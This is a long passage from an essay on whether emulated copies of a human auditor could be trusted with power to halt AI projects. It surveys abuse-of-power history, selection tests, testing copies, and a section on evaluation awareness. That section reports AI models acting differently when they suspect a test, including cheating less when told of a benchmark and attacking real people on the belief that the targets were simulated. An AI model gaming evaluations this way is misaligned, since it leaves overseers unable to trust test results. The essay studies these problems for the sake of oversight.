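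It isn't clear that power changed J. Edgar Hoover. The arrests of 1919 and 1920 suggest that he was always willing to treat political opponents as criminals, and that in 1924 he was working for an attorney general who wouldn't allow it. Later superiors encouraged him. Franklin Roosevelt asked him in 1936 to gather intelligence on communists and fascists. Whether or not power changed him, a government that had watched his first ten years as director would have learned little about his fortieth. The people best placed to stop him also found him useful, and a government might find copies useful in the same way if they kept it informed about every AI project in the country.

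### Who reaches power, and who never tries

Nearly everyone in these records wanted the job. Presidents campaign for years, and the leaders of coups risk their lives. If ambitious people are more likely to abuse power, then power will look more corrupting in the records than it would be for an auditor who never sought it.

Hereditary monarchs offer a partial check, because they inherited power instead of competing for it, and plenty of them were tyrants. But they grew up at court, among people who told them they were born to rule. Ancient Athens came closer to an experiment by choosing the members of its governing council by lot. Members served for a year, could serve only twice in their lives and had to account for their conduct afterwards. We can't tell what the same men would have done without these tight controls.

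The records also don't show which leaders wanted to keep power but didn't try because they saw that they would fail. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana left office when his term expired, so Versteeg and colleagues rightly don't count him among those who tried to stay. We know he wanted to stay only because he later admitted it, saying he had taken no steps because he knew they would never succeed. *Time to go* (2023), a study of African presidents, usefully separates those who respected term limits from those who tried to break them and failed, but Rawlings would still appear to have respected them.

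This could change the numbers a lot. On 174 of the 234 occasions, nobody made a serious attempt. Suppose the president was in Rawlings's position on a third of those (an invented fraction). Then the president would have stayed if possible on 118 of the 234, about half. The true fraction could be much lower or much higher, and we can't tell from the record of exits.

These two problems distort the evidence in opposite directions. The selection of ambitious people makes the auditor look more dangerous than the auditor may be, while hidden restraint makes leaders in general look safer than they are. We don't know how large either effect is, so we can't assume they cancel out.

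### Character and institutions

Arana Araya tried to measure how much the individual leader matters by asking experts to rate the personalities of Latin American presidents who governed between 1945 and 2012. Presidents with a very low score for dominance had a predicted 0.2% chance of trying to relax the term limit, compared with 16.3% for those with the highest score. The predicted chance was 1.4% for presidents with a lot of political experience and 9% for those with none.

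The experts knew how these presidents had behaved, so they may have rated some as dominant because those presidents had tried to stay in power. Arana Araya used several statistical methods to deal with such problems, but it's hard to rule this one out completely. The result agrees with the experiments that linked dominance to cheating. It also suggests that thirty years of auditing may not be the right sort of experience. Arana Araya thinks that political newcomers see fewer obstacles and haven't absorbed the informal rules that restrain career politicians. The auditor knows the informal rules of auditing, but nobody has yet developed such rules for an official who can halt every project in the country.

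Institutions affected how much personality mattered. Dominant and inexperienced presidents were most disruptive when they had strong powers over legislation, led new parties and faced courts that weren't fully independent.

A few people have held power under two sets of rules, so we can compare how the same person ruled under each. King Leopold II of Belgium is a stark example. At home he was a constitutional monarch who had to work with an elected parliament. At the same time, from 1885 to 1908, he ruled the Congo Free State as his personal possession, with no parliament there to answer to. His agents took hostages, mutilated people and killed them to force others to collect rubber and ivory. Historians disagree about the number of deaths, but many estimates run into the millions.

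Leopold may have cared less about the Congolese than about Belgians, since he never visited the Congo, wanted its profits and shared the racism of his time. That makes the comparison imperfect, but the copies would be just as distant from most of the people they affected.

Álvaro Uribe of Colombia is a milder example. He got the constitution amended so that he could serve a second term, which he won in 2006. He then sought a third, but the Constitutional Court blocked it. He left office peacefully in 2010, in large part because of that ruling.

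The evidence that institutions matter seems stronger to me than the evidence about character, partly because courts are easier to observe than motives. But Sulla and Caesar behaved differently in the same office, and Washington refused support that another general might have used. A government that carefully chose whom to copy would probably reduce its risk. But it could easily lose more than it gained if it then removed the courts, colleagues and deadlines that had restrained people like the auditor.

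### Why no ruler was in a copy's position

Human rulers age, so even those whom nobody can remove eventually lose power. In the Archigos data, 244 spells in power, about one in twelve, ended because the leader died naturally or retired in poor health. Teodoro Obiang of Equatorial Guinea, the longest-serving of the current presidents listed by Grothe and Vaughan, had been in office for 47 years by July 2026. A copy that started work on 1 January at 100 times human speed would have worked the equivalent of 47 years by late June, without growing frail or forgetful. It would do six months' work, the term Rome allowed a dictator, in less than two days.

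Rulers also sleep, fall ill and lose track of things, which gives rivals a chance to talk to each other. They need helpers too. Sulla relied on soldiers and Hoover on agents and filing clerks, any of whom could refuse an order, leak a document or change sides. Copies could do much of that work themselves.

In other ways a copy's position would be weaker than Caesar's. It would have no army, and it would run on machines that somebody else could turn off, so the government might reasonably feel safer with 1,000 auditors than Rome did with one general. But an off switch restrains a copy only if somebody is prepared to use it, and none of the eight presidents who had the authority to dismiss Hoover did so.

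## Choosing whom to copy

Employers and voters have always had to guess how people would behave in jobs they had never done. The government's guess is harder than most because it must pick one candidate who will stay trustworthy with more power than any candidate has ever held. Nobody has checked whether a selection test can predict that. Researchers have only checked whether tests predict lesser misconduct, such as stealing from an employer or inventing an expense claim.

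### Integrity tests

Many employers give job applicants an integrity test, a questionnaire that asks about theft and rule-breaking or measures related traits such as self-control. A test's *validity* is the correlation between people's scores and how they behave at work. A validity of 0 means the scores don't help predict behavior, and 1 means they predict it perfectly.

An early review, *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, pooled 665 such correlations and concluded that the tests predicted theft, disciplinary problems and absenteeism well. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) applied stricter standards and found that validity depended heavily on who reported the misconduct. It was 0.42 when employees described their own misconduct, 0.15 when researchers used employee records, and 0.11 when other people reported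 it.

If scores and conduct both follow bell curves, a candidate from the better-scoring half has a 64% chance of being in the better-behaved half when the validity is 0.42, and a 55% chance when it is 0.15. Choosing at random would give a 50% chance.

The 0.42 is probably too high, because it compares two things that people said about themselves. Someone who won't admit to stealing on the test may not admit to it in a survey either. But 0.15 is probably too low, since employers never find out about most misconduct and so can't record it.

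Specialists still disagree about the figures. Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran, who wrote the earlier, favourable review, replied in *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well* (2012) that the stricter review had used only part of the available data and included some questionnaires that weren't integrity tests. Test publishers also have an interest in the answer. For job performance, Van Iddekinge and colleagues found a validity of 0.27 in publishers' studies and 0.12 in all others.

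A later revision lowered the estimates for most hiring methods. Employers usually know only how the people they hired turned out, which tends to make a test look weaker than it is, so researchers adjust the figures upwards. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, describe flaws in how earlier reviews made this adjustment. According to Master-HR's *New study providing updated validity estimates*, the revised figure for integrity tests is 0.31, down from 0.41, but it is for predicting job performance, not misconduct. The same table gives only 0.07 for years of experience, so the government should give much more weight to what the auditor did in those thirty years than to the length of the career.

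### Personality and faking

Honesty-humility is one of the six traits in HEXACO, a widely used model of personality. High scorers describe themselves as sincere, fair, modest and not very interested in wealth. Reviews usually find that it predicts workplace misconduct better than the other five traits, and Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler found that low scorers cheated more in several games of chance. The government should want a candidate who scores high, but the results of Bendahan and colleagues suggest that an honest person may still grow more selfish with power.

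Psychologists often study three darker traits together: Machiavellianism, a cynical readiness to manipulate people; narcissism, an inflated sense of self-importance; and psychopathy, a mix of callousness and lack of restraint. In *The individual and situational factors predicting unethical behaviour in the workplace*, Evans, Bartlett and colleagues repeated two experiments from 1996 with 2,218 people. Participants imagined working for a company where they could inflate their expense claims, and said whether they would. Machiavellianism had a moderate effect on their answers and on the unethical behaviour that 1,747 people reported from their own jobs. Its correlations with the intention to cheat were 0.22 and 0.24 in the original experiments.

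Narcissism is a particular problem for a selection panel because narcissistic people often make a good first impression and tend to emerge as leaders in groups of strangers. They may admit to the trait, since many see nothing wrong with it. Psychopathy is harder to measure in a successful professional. Robert Hare developed the best-known checklist for it by studying prisoners, and a trained rater fills it in from interviews and official files. There is no such file on an auditor without a criminal record, and a questionnaire may not help, because a manipulative auditor has no reason to answer it truthfully.

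Candidates can fake any of these questionnaires. Someone asked whether they would spend counterfeit money if they were sure of getting away with it can easily tell which answer is wanted, especially after thirty years of investigating fraud. Raising the pass mark can increase the share of fakers among those who pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one candidate in ten can fake a perfect score and one in twenty of the others earns it honestly. Out of 1,000 candidates, 100 fakers and 45 honest people get perfect scores, so a government that considers only them will pick a faker more than two times in three.

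### Games for money

Researchers can avoid some of this by watching what people do when a lie pays. In Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2018), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, 862 students in Copenhagen played 40 rounds of a guessing game. They thought of a number from 1 to 6, watched a die roll on the screen and then reported which number they had thought of. A correct guess earned them an extra 2 kroner, about 33 cents. Nobody could prove that any particular report was a lie, but an honest player should be right about one time in six. If a player reports *Y* correct guesses, the estimated share of rounds in which they cheated is

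$$\frac{6}{5}\left(\frac{Y}{40}-\frac{1}{6}\right)$$

Someone who reports 20 correct guesses therefore gets an estimate of 40%. Between 14% and 17% of the students hardly cheated, while between 17% and 23% cheated almost every time.

The game is better for comparing groups than for judging one person. A student who cheats in one round out of ten will report 10 correct guesses on average, but about 12% of students who never cheat will report at least 10 by luck. Playing more rounds would fix that, but a candidate could still recognise the game and behave well for half an hour.

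Still, the game does predict some behavior outside the laboratory. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang used a similar task in India and found that government nurses who cheated more were also more likely to be fraudulently absent from work. Such absence is an abuse of a public job, but it is very different from halting a rival's project.

### Past conduct

A background check can rule out a candidate convicted of fraud, but a clean result may only mean that the candidate was never caught, so the government would do better to look for undetected misconduct.

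Liu, Peng and Wang (2026), in *A Few Bad Apples*, did this on a large scale by running plagiarism-detection software on more than half a million Chinese graduate dissertations and then looking at what became of the students who plagiarised. Some had become judges. Because courts assign similar cases to judges more or less at random, Liu and colleagues could compare how different judges handled them. Judges who had plagiarised ruled more often in favour of well-connected people, and their rulings attracted more appeals. These judges were also more likely to be investigated for corruption later.

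This is some of the best evidence available for the government's purposes, because it links a small, hidden act of dishonesty to how people used real power years later. The difference is an average, and plenty of judges who plagiarised may be fair. It shrank when courts livestreamed the trials, which fits the experiments in which an audience made powerful people more generous.

Liu and colleagues also surveyed experienced professionals to find out what plagiarism indicates about a person. Plagiarism was linked most strongly to cheating in games played for money, and generally not to what people said about their own honesty. This is another reason to examine what candidates have done instead of asking them how honest they are.

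However, standards lose some of their value once people know them. When Chinese universities adopted the detection software, plagiarism fell, but partly because some students kept their copying just under the limit for getting a degree. Current candidates can't change their pasts after learning how the government will search them, but future candidates will start preparing early.

One early dishonest act may also lead to others. In Argentina, a lottery helped decide which young men had to do military service, and those with unlucky numbers had a strong reason to cheat in the medical examination. Cruces, Rossi and Schargrodsky (2023), in *Dishonesty and Public Employment*, found that the men who were more likely to have cheated were also more likely to later hold public jobs not awarded on merit. The lottery numbers were random, so the result can't be explained simply by dishonest men preferring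 public jobs. Perhaps the contact who arranged a false diagnosis could also arrange a job, or perhaps cheating once made it easier to cheat again.

### How many abusers pass a good test

Suppose 20% of the candidates would abuse the power, and a test catches 70% of them but also wrongly rejects 20% of the rest. Out of 1,000 candidates, 200 would abuse it. The test catches 140 of these and lets 60 through. It also lets through 640 of the 800 trustworthy candidates. So 60 of the 700 who pass, or 8.6%, would abuse the power.

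In general, if *b* is the share of candidates who would abuse power, *s* the share of those whom the test catches and *f* the share of the others whom it wrongly rejects, then the share of abusers among those who pass is

$$\frac{b(1-s)}{b(1-s)+(1-b)(1-f)}$$

The result depends heavily on who applied. If ambitious people apply and raise the starting share from 20% to 50%, the same test leaves 27%.

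These numbers are illustrative, and the test is much better than any integrity test. To compare them, we can use the bell curves again, treat the worst-behaved 20% as the abusers, and have each test reject 30% of the candidates, as the imaginary one does. A test with a validity of 0.42 then catches about 53% of the abusers, and a test with a validity of 0.15 catches about 38%. If each test makes the same kinds of error when abusers are more common, the results are:

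| Test | Abusers among those who pass, if 20% at the start | If 50% at the start |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 20% | 50% |
| Validity 0.15 | 18% | 46% |
| Validity 0.42 | 14% | 38% |
| The illustrative test | 8.6% | 27% |

The test hardly changes anything if its validity is what researchers found using employee records. Who applies matters much more than which questionnaire they fill out.

A second test helps a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two independent tests as good as the illustrative one would cut 20% to 3.4%. But two questionnaires that the same candidate can fake are little better than one, so the second test should be a different kind, such as a search of old records or interviews with people who had reason to dislike the candidate.

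### Do dishonest people seek public power?

Plato thought a city is best governed when its rulers are the least eager to rule. Evidence from several countries suggests that whether he was right depends on what the job offers.

In India, Hanna and Wang found that students who cheated more in the dice game were more likely to want government jobs. Barfort and colleagues found the opposite in Denmark. Students who ranked public administration among their top two choices cheated 36% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. India has much more corruption, so a dishonest person there may expect to earn more from a public job.

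Pay also seems to matter. Danish graduates in these fields can earn about 5,000 kroner more a month in the private sector, and the students who cared most about money were both less honest and less interested in public jobs. Barfort and colleagues asked the students to choose between jobs at various imaginary salaries. As public pay rose, the group choosing public jobs became more dishonest on average, and once the public job paid at least 10,000 kroner more than the private one, that group cheated more than those who chose the private sector. The choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that governments can't attract honest employees simply by raising salaries.

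Corruption alone doesn't explain the pattern. *Self-Selection into Public Service When Corruption is Widespread* (Gans-Morse, Kalgin and colleagues, 2021) reports that Moscow students who wanted public jobs cheated and bribed less than those heading for the private sector, and gave more to charity. But those aiming for the more prestigious federal civil service were in some ways closer to the private-sector group. At a regional university, would-be civil servants bribed less but cheated more. Gans-Morse and colleagues suggest that Russian business may offer greedy people even better opportunities than the state does, that the universities may be unusually honest, or that the state may attract some idealists. They also suggest that officials may become corrupt after they join. If that is the main reason, testing applicants would not detect the problem.

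China looks more like India. Liu and colleagues found serious plagiarism in the dissertations of 19% of public officials and 14% of people in the private sector. Within the public sector, the plagiarists were promoted 10–15% faster.

Attractive career prospects don't always bring in worse people. Ashraf, Bandiera and Lee randomly varied whether recruitment advertisements for nurses in Zambia offered career benefits (*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent*). The offer attracted applicants who cared less about helping others, but only among the less talented. So a government that considers only excellent auditors may have less to fear from making an attractive offer.

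None of these differences is large enough to turn 20% into 50%. If the Chinese ratio of 19 to 14 applied to the illustrative candidates, the share of abusers before the test would rise from 20% to about 27%, and about 12% of those who passed would be abusers. But the people studied were mostly choosing ordinary careers. The chance to fill 1,000 powerful posts with copies of yourself is a much stranger offer, with no salary to attract the greedy or put off the idealistic. It may appeal most to people who want power, are sure of their own judgement or hope to outlive their bodies.

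### Choosing partly by lot

A lottery gives ambitious people no advantage. From 1268 the Venetians chose their doge, the head of state, through alternating rounds of voting and drawing lots, which made it hard for any family to control the result.

Joël Berger, Margit Osterloh and colleagues tested a simpler version in a laboratory experiment published in 2020. Some leaders won their position in a competition, some got it by lottery, and others got it through a lottery among the best competitors. Overconfident leaders who had won outright were more inclined to abuse their position than overconfident leaders chosen partly by chance. Knowing that you were partly lucky may make it harder to believe you deserve a bigger share. In experiments from the 1990s, Alexander Haslam and colleagues found that small groups solved survival problems better with a randomly chosen leader than with one they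 had formally selected.

These were small groups with little at stake. A lottery can keep the starting share of abusers near that of the whole profession if the government draws from a list of everyone qualified, not just volunteers. But it doesn't make anyone honest. Bendahan and colleagues appointed all their leaders at random, and many still took money from their followers.

The government must also keep track of who refuses. Suppose that 20% of the auditors on the list would abuse the power, and that all of them accept when drawn, while only a quarter of the others do. Out of every 100 people drawn, 20 would-be abusers and 20 trustworthy people accept. The share of abusers among those who accept is back to 50%, even though the draw was fair. A government could reduce this effect by finding out why people refuse and changing the arrangement to make it acceptable to them, for example by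 promising that they can end it. It shouldn't force them, since a copy of someone who objected to being copied would start with a serious grievance.

Ancient Athens also chose 500 councillors by lot each year, so one bad draw did little harm. The government would draw only one person and fill 1,000 posts with copies of them.

### One mistake in every copy

Suppose the government hires 1,000 different people who have passed the illustrative test. About 86 of them will abuse their power, and more than 900 honest colleagues could notice. If it instead makes 1,000 copies of one person who has passed, the average number of abusers is still 86, but there is a 91.4% chance that none of the copies starts out as an abuser and an 8.6% chance that all of them do.

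Copying is safer than hiring separately when one official can do the harm alone, such as by leaking a secret. A thousand separate hires will almost certainly include someone willing to leak it, while a thousand copies probably won't. But some abuses need most of the officials to cooperate or keep quiet, such as halting every project that might replace them. The chance that more than half of 1,000 separate hires would be abusers is practically zero. With copies the chance is 8.6%, and in that case all of them would be abusers, leaving no honest inspector to report the others.

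Copying also lets the government choose much more carefully. A budget for three days of checks on each of 1,000 recruits would pay for 3,000 days of checks on one person. The government can be stricter too, because it needs only one candidate and loses little by turning away good ones. Under the same bell-curve assumptions, considering only the best-scoring tenth reduces the share of abusers from 20% to about 4% if the test has a validity of 0.42, but only to about 13% if the validity is 0.15. Both figures assume that nobody fakes, and fakers benefit most when the pass mark is strictest.

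### The auditor as a candidate

The government has so far worked backwards, starting with one respected auditor and then asking whether to trust them. Auditors earn respect partly by doing good work and partly by being good at getting noticed. The government would learn more by listing all the country's experienced auditors, drawing perhaps fifty names and adding this auditor to them on equal terms.

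Investigators could then redo a random sample of each candidate's old audits, looking for findings that the candidate softened for a friend or made harsher for a critic. They should talk to former assistants and to the owners of small firms, who could not easily have complained at the time. Expense claims from twenty years ago may be more informative than references from ministers, and a moving speech about public service should count for very little. Hidden dishonesty should count against a candidate even if the sums were small. So should a habit of punishing critics, a strong need to dominate (which the experiments linked to cheating) and any lobbying to be chosen.

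The most valuable finding would be that the auditor turned down a real temptation when nobody seemed likely to find out. Suppose that 80% of trustworthy people and 40% of would-be abusers would have refused a particular bribe. If an auditor who passed the illustrative test also refused that bribe, the chance that they would abuse the power would fall from 8.6% to about 4.5%. A second refusal of the same kind, if independent of the first, would bring it to about 2.3%.

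That is still about one chance in 43 of filling all 1,000 posts with the wrong person, and the bribe was a much smaller temptation than the authority to halt any project in the country. No search of the auditor's past can show how the auditor would respond to that larger temptation. But the government could put a copy in situations the auditor never faced and watch what it does before giving it any real power.

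## Testing a copy before giving it authority

An employer can test whether an accountant would take a bribe by having someone offer one, but probably only once, since the accountant will be on guard afterwards. The government can repeat the test on a copy as often as it likes. It saves the copy's state, offers a bribe and records the answer, then restores the saved state and offers a larger bribe to the copy, which has no memory of the first.

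In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) described how testing could produce copies with trusted motives. Copies made from one saved state start with the same loyalties, so testers could put some of them through staged situations and exhaustive psychological tests, observe their software directly, and apply the results to the rest. However, a tyrant could use the same method to find loyal police officers. The government should test whether the copies do the auditor's job honestly, even when their findings would embarrass the minister.

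Testers would learn most by changing one detail at a time. Suppose they offer 1,000 copies of the auditor money to ignore a laboratory's safety failures, and tell half of them that a colleague will read the correspondence. If 1% of the copies told this accept and 30% of the rest do (both figures are invented), much of the auditor's honesty comes from fear of exposure, which thirty years of clean audits might never have revealed. Testers could also raise the apparent chance of getting away with it until some copies accept. This would find the same kind of threshold as the ambitious official's 14%.

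A thousand copies running at 100 times human speed could complete 3,000 such trials, each lasting one subjective day, in about 43 minutes. Whether ending the test copies wrongs them is a separate question.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the copies behave well in all 3,000 trials. If a copy fails each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. With 95% confidence, we can rule out any failure rate that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The limit is

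$$p = 1-0.05^{1/3000} \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%$$

If 1,000 copies each made ten important decisions per subjective year, they would make a million over 100 subjective years. Even a 0.1% failure rate would mean about 1,000 failures.

Kovarik and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment Awareness Matters More Than Evaluation Awareness*, calculate that a system misbehaving once in 10,000 times has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests and a 74% chance of passing 3,000. After passing, it would misbehave about 100 times in a million decisions.

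Three million clean trials would lower the limit to one in a million, and the same 1,000 copies could finish them in a month. But that limit holds only if the trials are independent, and trials of one mind in similar scenes are not. If the software has no randomness, a copy restored to the same state and shown the same scene will give the same answer, so 3,000 runs provide no more evidence than one. Changing the names and the sums of money helps only a little, because whatever made the copy refuse one bribe will probably make it refuse the next.

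Survey statisticians have a similar problem when they interview several members of one household. They estimate how many independent answers the interviews are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here *n* is the number of trials, *m* is the number of trials per scene, and ρ measures how alike the results within a scene are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If the 3,000 trials are 100 versions each of 30 scenes, and ρ is 0.5, they count as only about 59 independent trials. The limit on the failure rate then rises from 0.1% to about 5%, or 50,000 failures in a million decisions. This is only a rough guide, and testers can't estimate ρ from a clean record. They would do better to write scenes that appeal to different motives, such as greed, revenge, loyalty to a friend and fear of deletion, than to run more versions of the same scene.

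Failures in office would not be independent either, because the copies share the auditor's weaknesses and might all give way in the same week.

### The King Lear problem

Shakespeare's King Lear gives his kingdom to the two daughters who flatter him, and they treat him with contempt once they have it. Holden Karnofsky uses the story in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (Cold Takes) to explain why the way someone behaves without power over you makes it hard to predict how they will behave with it. The same difficulty applies to testing the copies, because the government decides during the tests which copies to delete and which to put to work, but the copies will have some power over the government once they can halt any project.

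Karnofsky compares this to the Volkswagen scandal of 2015. Volkswagen had programmed engines to switch on emissions controls only during laboratory tests, so they emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide on the road. Karnofsky guesses that regulators found out by testing cars on the road and figuring out how the cheating device worked. They could run a road test because one dirty car does little damage. The auditor's equivalent would be to give a copy real power over the country and see whether it gave the power back.

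A copy that suspects a test also has a selfish reason to behave well. Take the ambitious official with one chance in five of success, whose total for acting was +7. Suppose there is a probability *q* that the opportunity is a test, in which case the official is certain to get caught. The total becomes

$$(1-q)(0.2\times100-0.8\times10)-10q-5 = 7-22q$$

so the official refuses whenever *q* is above about 32%. The auditor agreed to the copying, so every copy would wake up knowing that the government meant to test it, and might reasonably put *q* at 90% during the first week. Even an official certain of success would refuse at that level.

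A would-be abuser wary enough to behave well in every trial would pass, and so would an honest copy, so a clean record cannot distinguish the two. The search of the auditor's past left a 2.3% chance of choosing an abuser. If half of all would-be abusers are that wary and the trials catch the other half, a clean record lowers the chance to about 1.2%. Running 3 million trials instead of 3,000 would not lower it further.

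More realistic tests would help only up to a point. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that a test has to be safe, while any useful authority allows some harm. A clever enough mind can look for that difference, and it needs to recognise only some of the real situations in which betrayal would benefit it. It can also consider how hard the scene would be to stage, as *If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?* points out. Forging a set of accounts is easy. It would be much harder to fake a month in which the copy halts the country's largest AI project, share prices fall and ministers resign, especially if the copy has subjective years to look for inconsistencies. So Kovarik and colleagues worry less about systems that recognise tests than about systems that sometimes recognise a real situation.

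The government could make it harder for the copies to tell real work from tests by restricting what they can look up, but copies that cannot check facts would not be much use as auditors.

### AI models that suspect a test

Current AI models often suspect that someone is testing them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in one test. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as intended.

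A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2's internal workings, in which awareness of a test seemed to shape a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse.

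Experiments that measured behaviour have had mixed results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task's instructions telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring its behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

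*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose and telling it a false one shifted its results substantially in opposite directions. A copy of an experienced auditor would probably guess the purpose of a staged bribe immediately.

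Evaluators can also disagree about why a model's behavior improved. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models detected that they were being evaluated.

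Some models misbehave because they think a situation isn't real, or at least give that as their reason. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and justified this with invalid arguments. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation. The government should do the same with a copy that takes a staged bribe and explains that it was only playing along, because the copy could give itself the same excuse in office.

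### Observing the copy's workings

Shulman's suggestion of observing the software directly could help, since testers might be able to check whether a copy believes the scene. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* describes an early version of this, in which researchers trained simple classifiers called probes on the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B, an older model. The probes could distinguish test prompts from prompts in real use, and they classified existing deception tests as test-like. With a reliable probe, the government could set aside every trial in which the copy saw through the scene. But if only 60 of the 3,000 trials remained, the limit on the failure rate would be about 5%, even if those 60 were independent.

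Researchers can also change what a model believes about its situation. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* reports that adding a pattern to a model's internal activity suppressed its awareness of tests and made it act as if it were in real use. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, suppressing features connected with fake or suspicious content made Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, mention tests less and misbehave more. But the alteration itself might cause the misbehaviour, so testers would need to compare the altered copy with others altered just as strongly in unrelated ways.

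The reasoning that a language model writes down is easier to read, but models can increasingly reason without writing. AISI estimated that, without showing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For previously tested models the figure was at most about 6 minutes, as 凤凰网 reports. An emulation would also think silently, as people do. Testers could record every simulated neuron, but they would still have to work out which pattern of activity meant "this is a test".

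### What a passed test permits

Passing a test is a good reason to give a copy authority in situations like those tested, but only weakly supports giving it much more. *The Human Substitution Test as a Terminal Diagnosis for AI Evaluations* says that we can't reliably test whether people are safe to give power to, and usually don't try. *The Argument*, a related piece, says that societies instead rely on monitoring, reputation, separated duties and trust built gradually. The government could also build trust gradually by running new trials from the saved state before each increase in authority.

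Engineers already test in stages. As Karnofsky notes, they crash test cars, drive them in quiet places and only then take them into traffic. The results of each stage predict the next reasonably well, and an occasional failure is not a catastrophe.

There is some evidence that this sort of prediction works for AI when the next stage resembles the last. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and used the results to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The worst forecast, for a kind of cheating with a calculator, was 21 times too low, apparently because the simulation did not match real use closely enough.

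The government could do something similar with audits that human auditors have already completed. It should also publish a forecast before each increase in authority and stop if the forecast turns out badly wrong. When a model designed for long tasks caused incidents, OpenAI paused its internal use and built new tests from the failures. OpenAI advises that tests should match real work in length as well as in kind, so one-day trials do little to help predict what a copy would do after years in office.

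An illustrative sequence, with the speed and number of copies held constant, might be:

| Stage | What the copy may do | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Redo completed audits | No effect on anyone |
| 2 | Advise on current audits that people decide | Influence over decisions |
| 3 | Demand documents from companies | Power over outsiders |
| 4 | Halt a small project for one day | Power to do damage |
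| 5 | Halt a small project until a person reviews it | Longer halts |
| 6 | Halt a large project for one day | Larger stakes |

The government should be particularly careful at stage 4, even though a one-day halt sounds trivial. The leaders studied by Bendahan and colleagues became more selfish mainly when they received a new option, and stage 4 gives the copy one.

Stages also offer little protection against a copy that is waiting for something worth taking. The ambitious official would behave perfectly at a 10% chance of success and act at 20%, and the step that raises the chance from one to the other may look ordinary to supervisors. The government should therefore judge each step by how much a dishonest copy could gain from it and whether people could still undo the damage. Nothing in the first six stages resembles authority over the projects to build the copies' replacements, so even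 a perfect record in them would not justify granting that authority.

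## How fast and how long to run a copy

The government plans to run the copies at 100 times human speed. Each copy would then live through many subjective years while little changed in the outside world, so it would seldom receive advice or correction.

Either effect can occur without the other. A copy running at human speed for a century lives 100 years, but people outside live at the same speed, and a critic can answer its mistakes the next morning. A copy running at 100 times human speed for less than four days lives only one year, but people outside can barely reach it during that year.

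### Waiting for an answer

The table shows how long some ordinary delays would seem to a copy.

| Speed | Reply that takes a day | Gap between weekly meetings | Court case that takes six months |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human speed | 1 day | 1 week | 6 months |
| 10 times | 10 days | 10 weeks | 5 years |
| 100 times | 100 days | 1.9 years | 50 years |
| 1,000 times | 2.7 years | 19 years | 500 years |

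Much of what keeps an official's judgement sound happens within minutes, such as a colleague looking doubtful or an engineer explaining over the phone why a suspicious reading is harmless. To a copy running at 100 times human speed, a sentence that takes five seconds to say would seem to last more than eight minutes.

The government could avoid most of this by pausing a copy whenever it is waiting for an answer. Suppose the copy runs at speed *s*, asks a person something after every *q* subjective days of work, and pauses until the answer arrives *d* calendar days later. Its average speed is

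$$\frac{q}{q/s+d}$$

If a copy asks people a question every ten subjective days and waits one real day for the answer, a running speed of 100 gives an average speed of about 9. Raising the running speed to 1,000 raises the average only to 9.9, and no computer could raise it past 10, because people would still take a day to answer each question. At a running speed of 100, the 1,000 copies would do about 9,000 person-years of work in the year instead of 100,000, and would still send people about 900 questions a day. A minister in a hurry would be tempted to let the copies ask less often.

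### How much people change

Even with pauses and good advice throughout, a copy that lives 100 subjective years may change a great deal.

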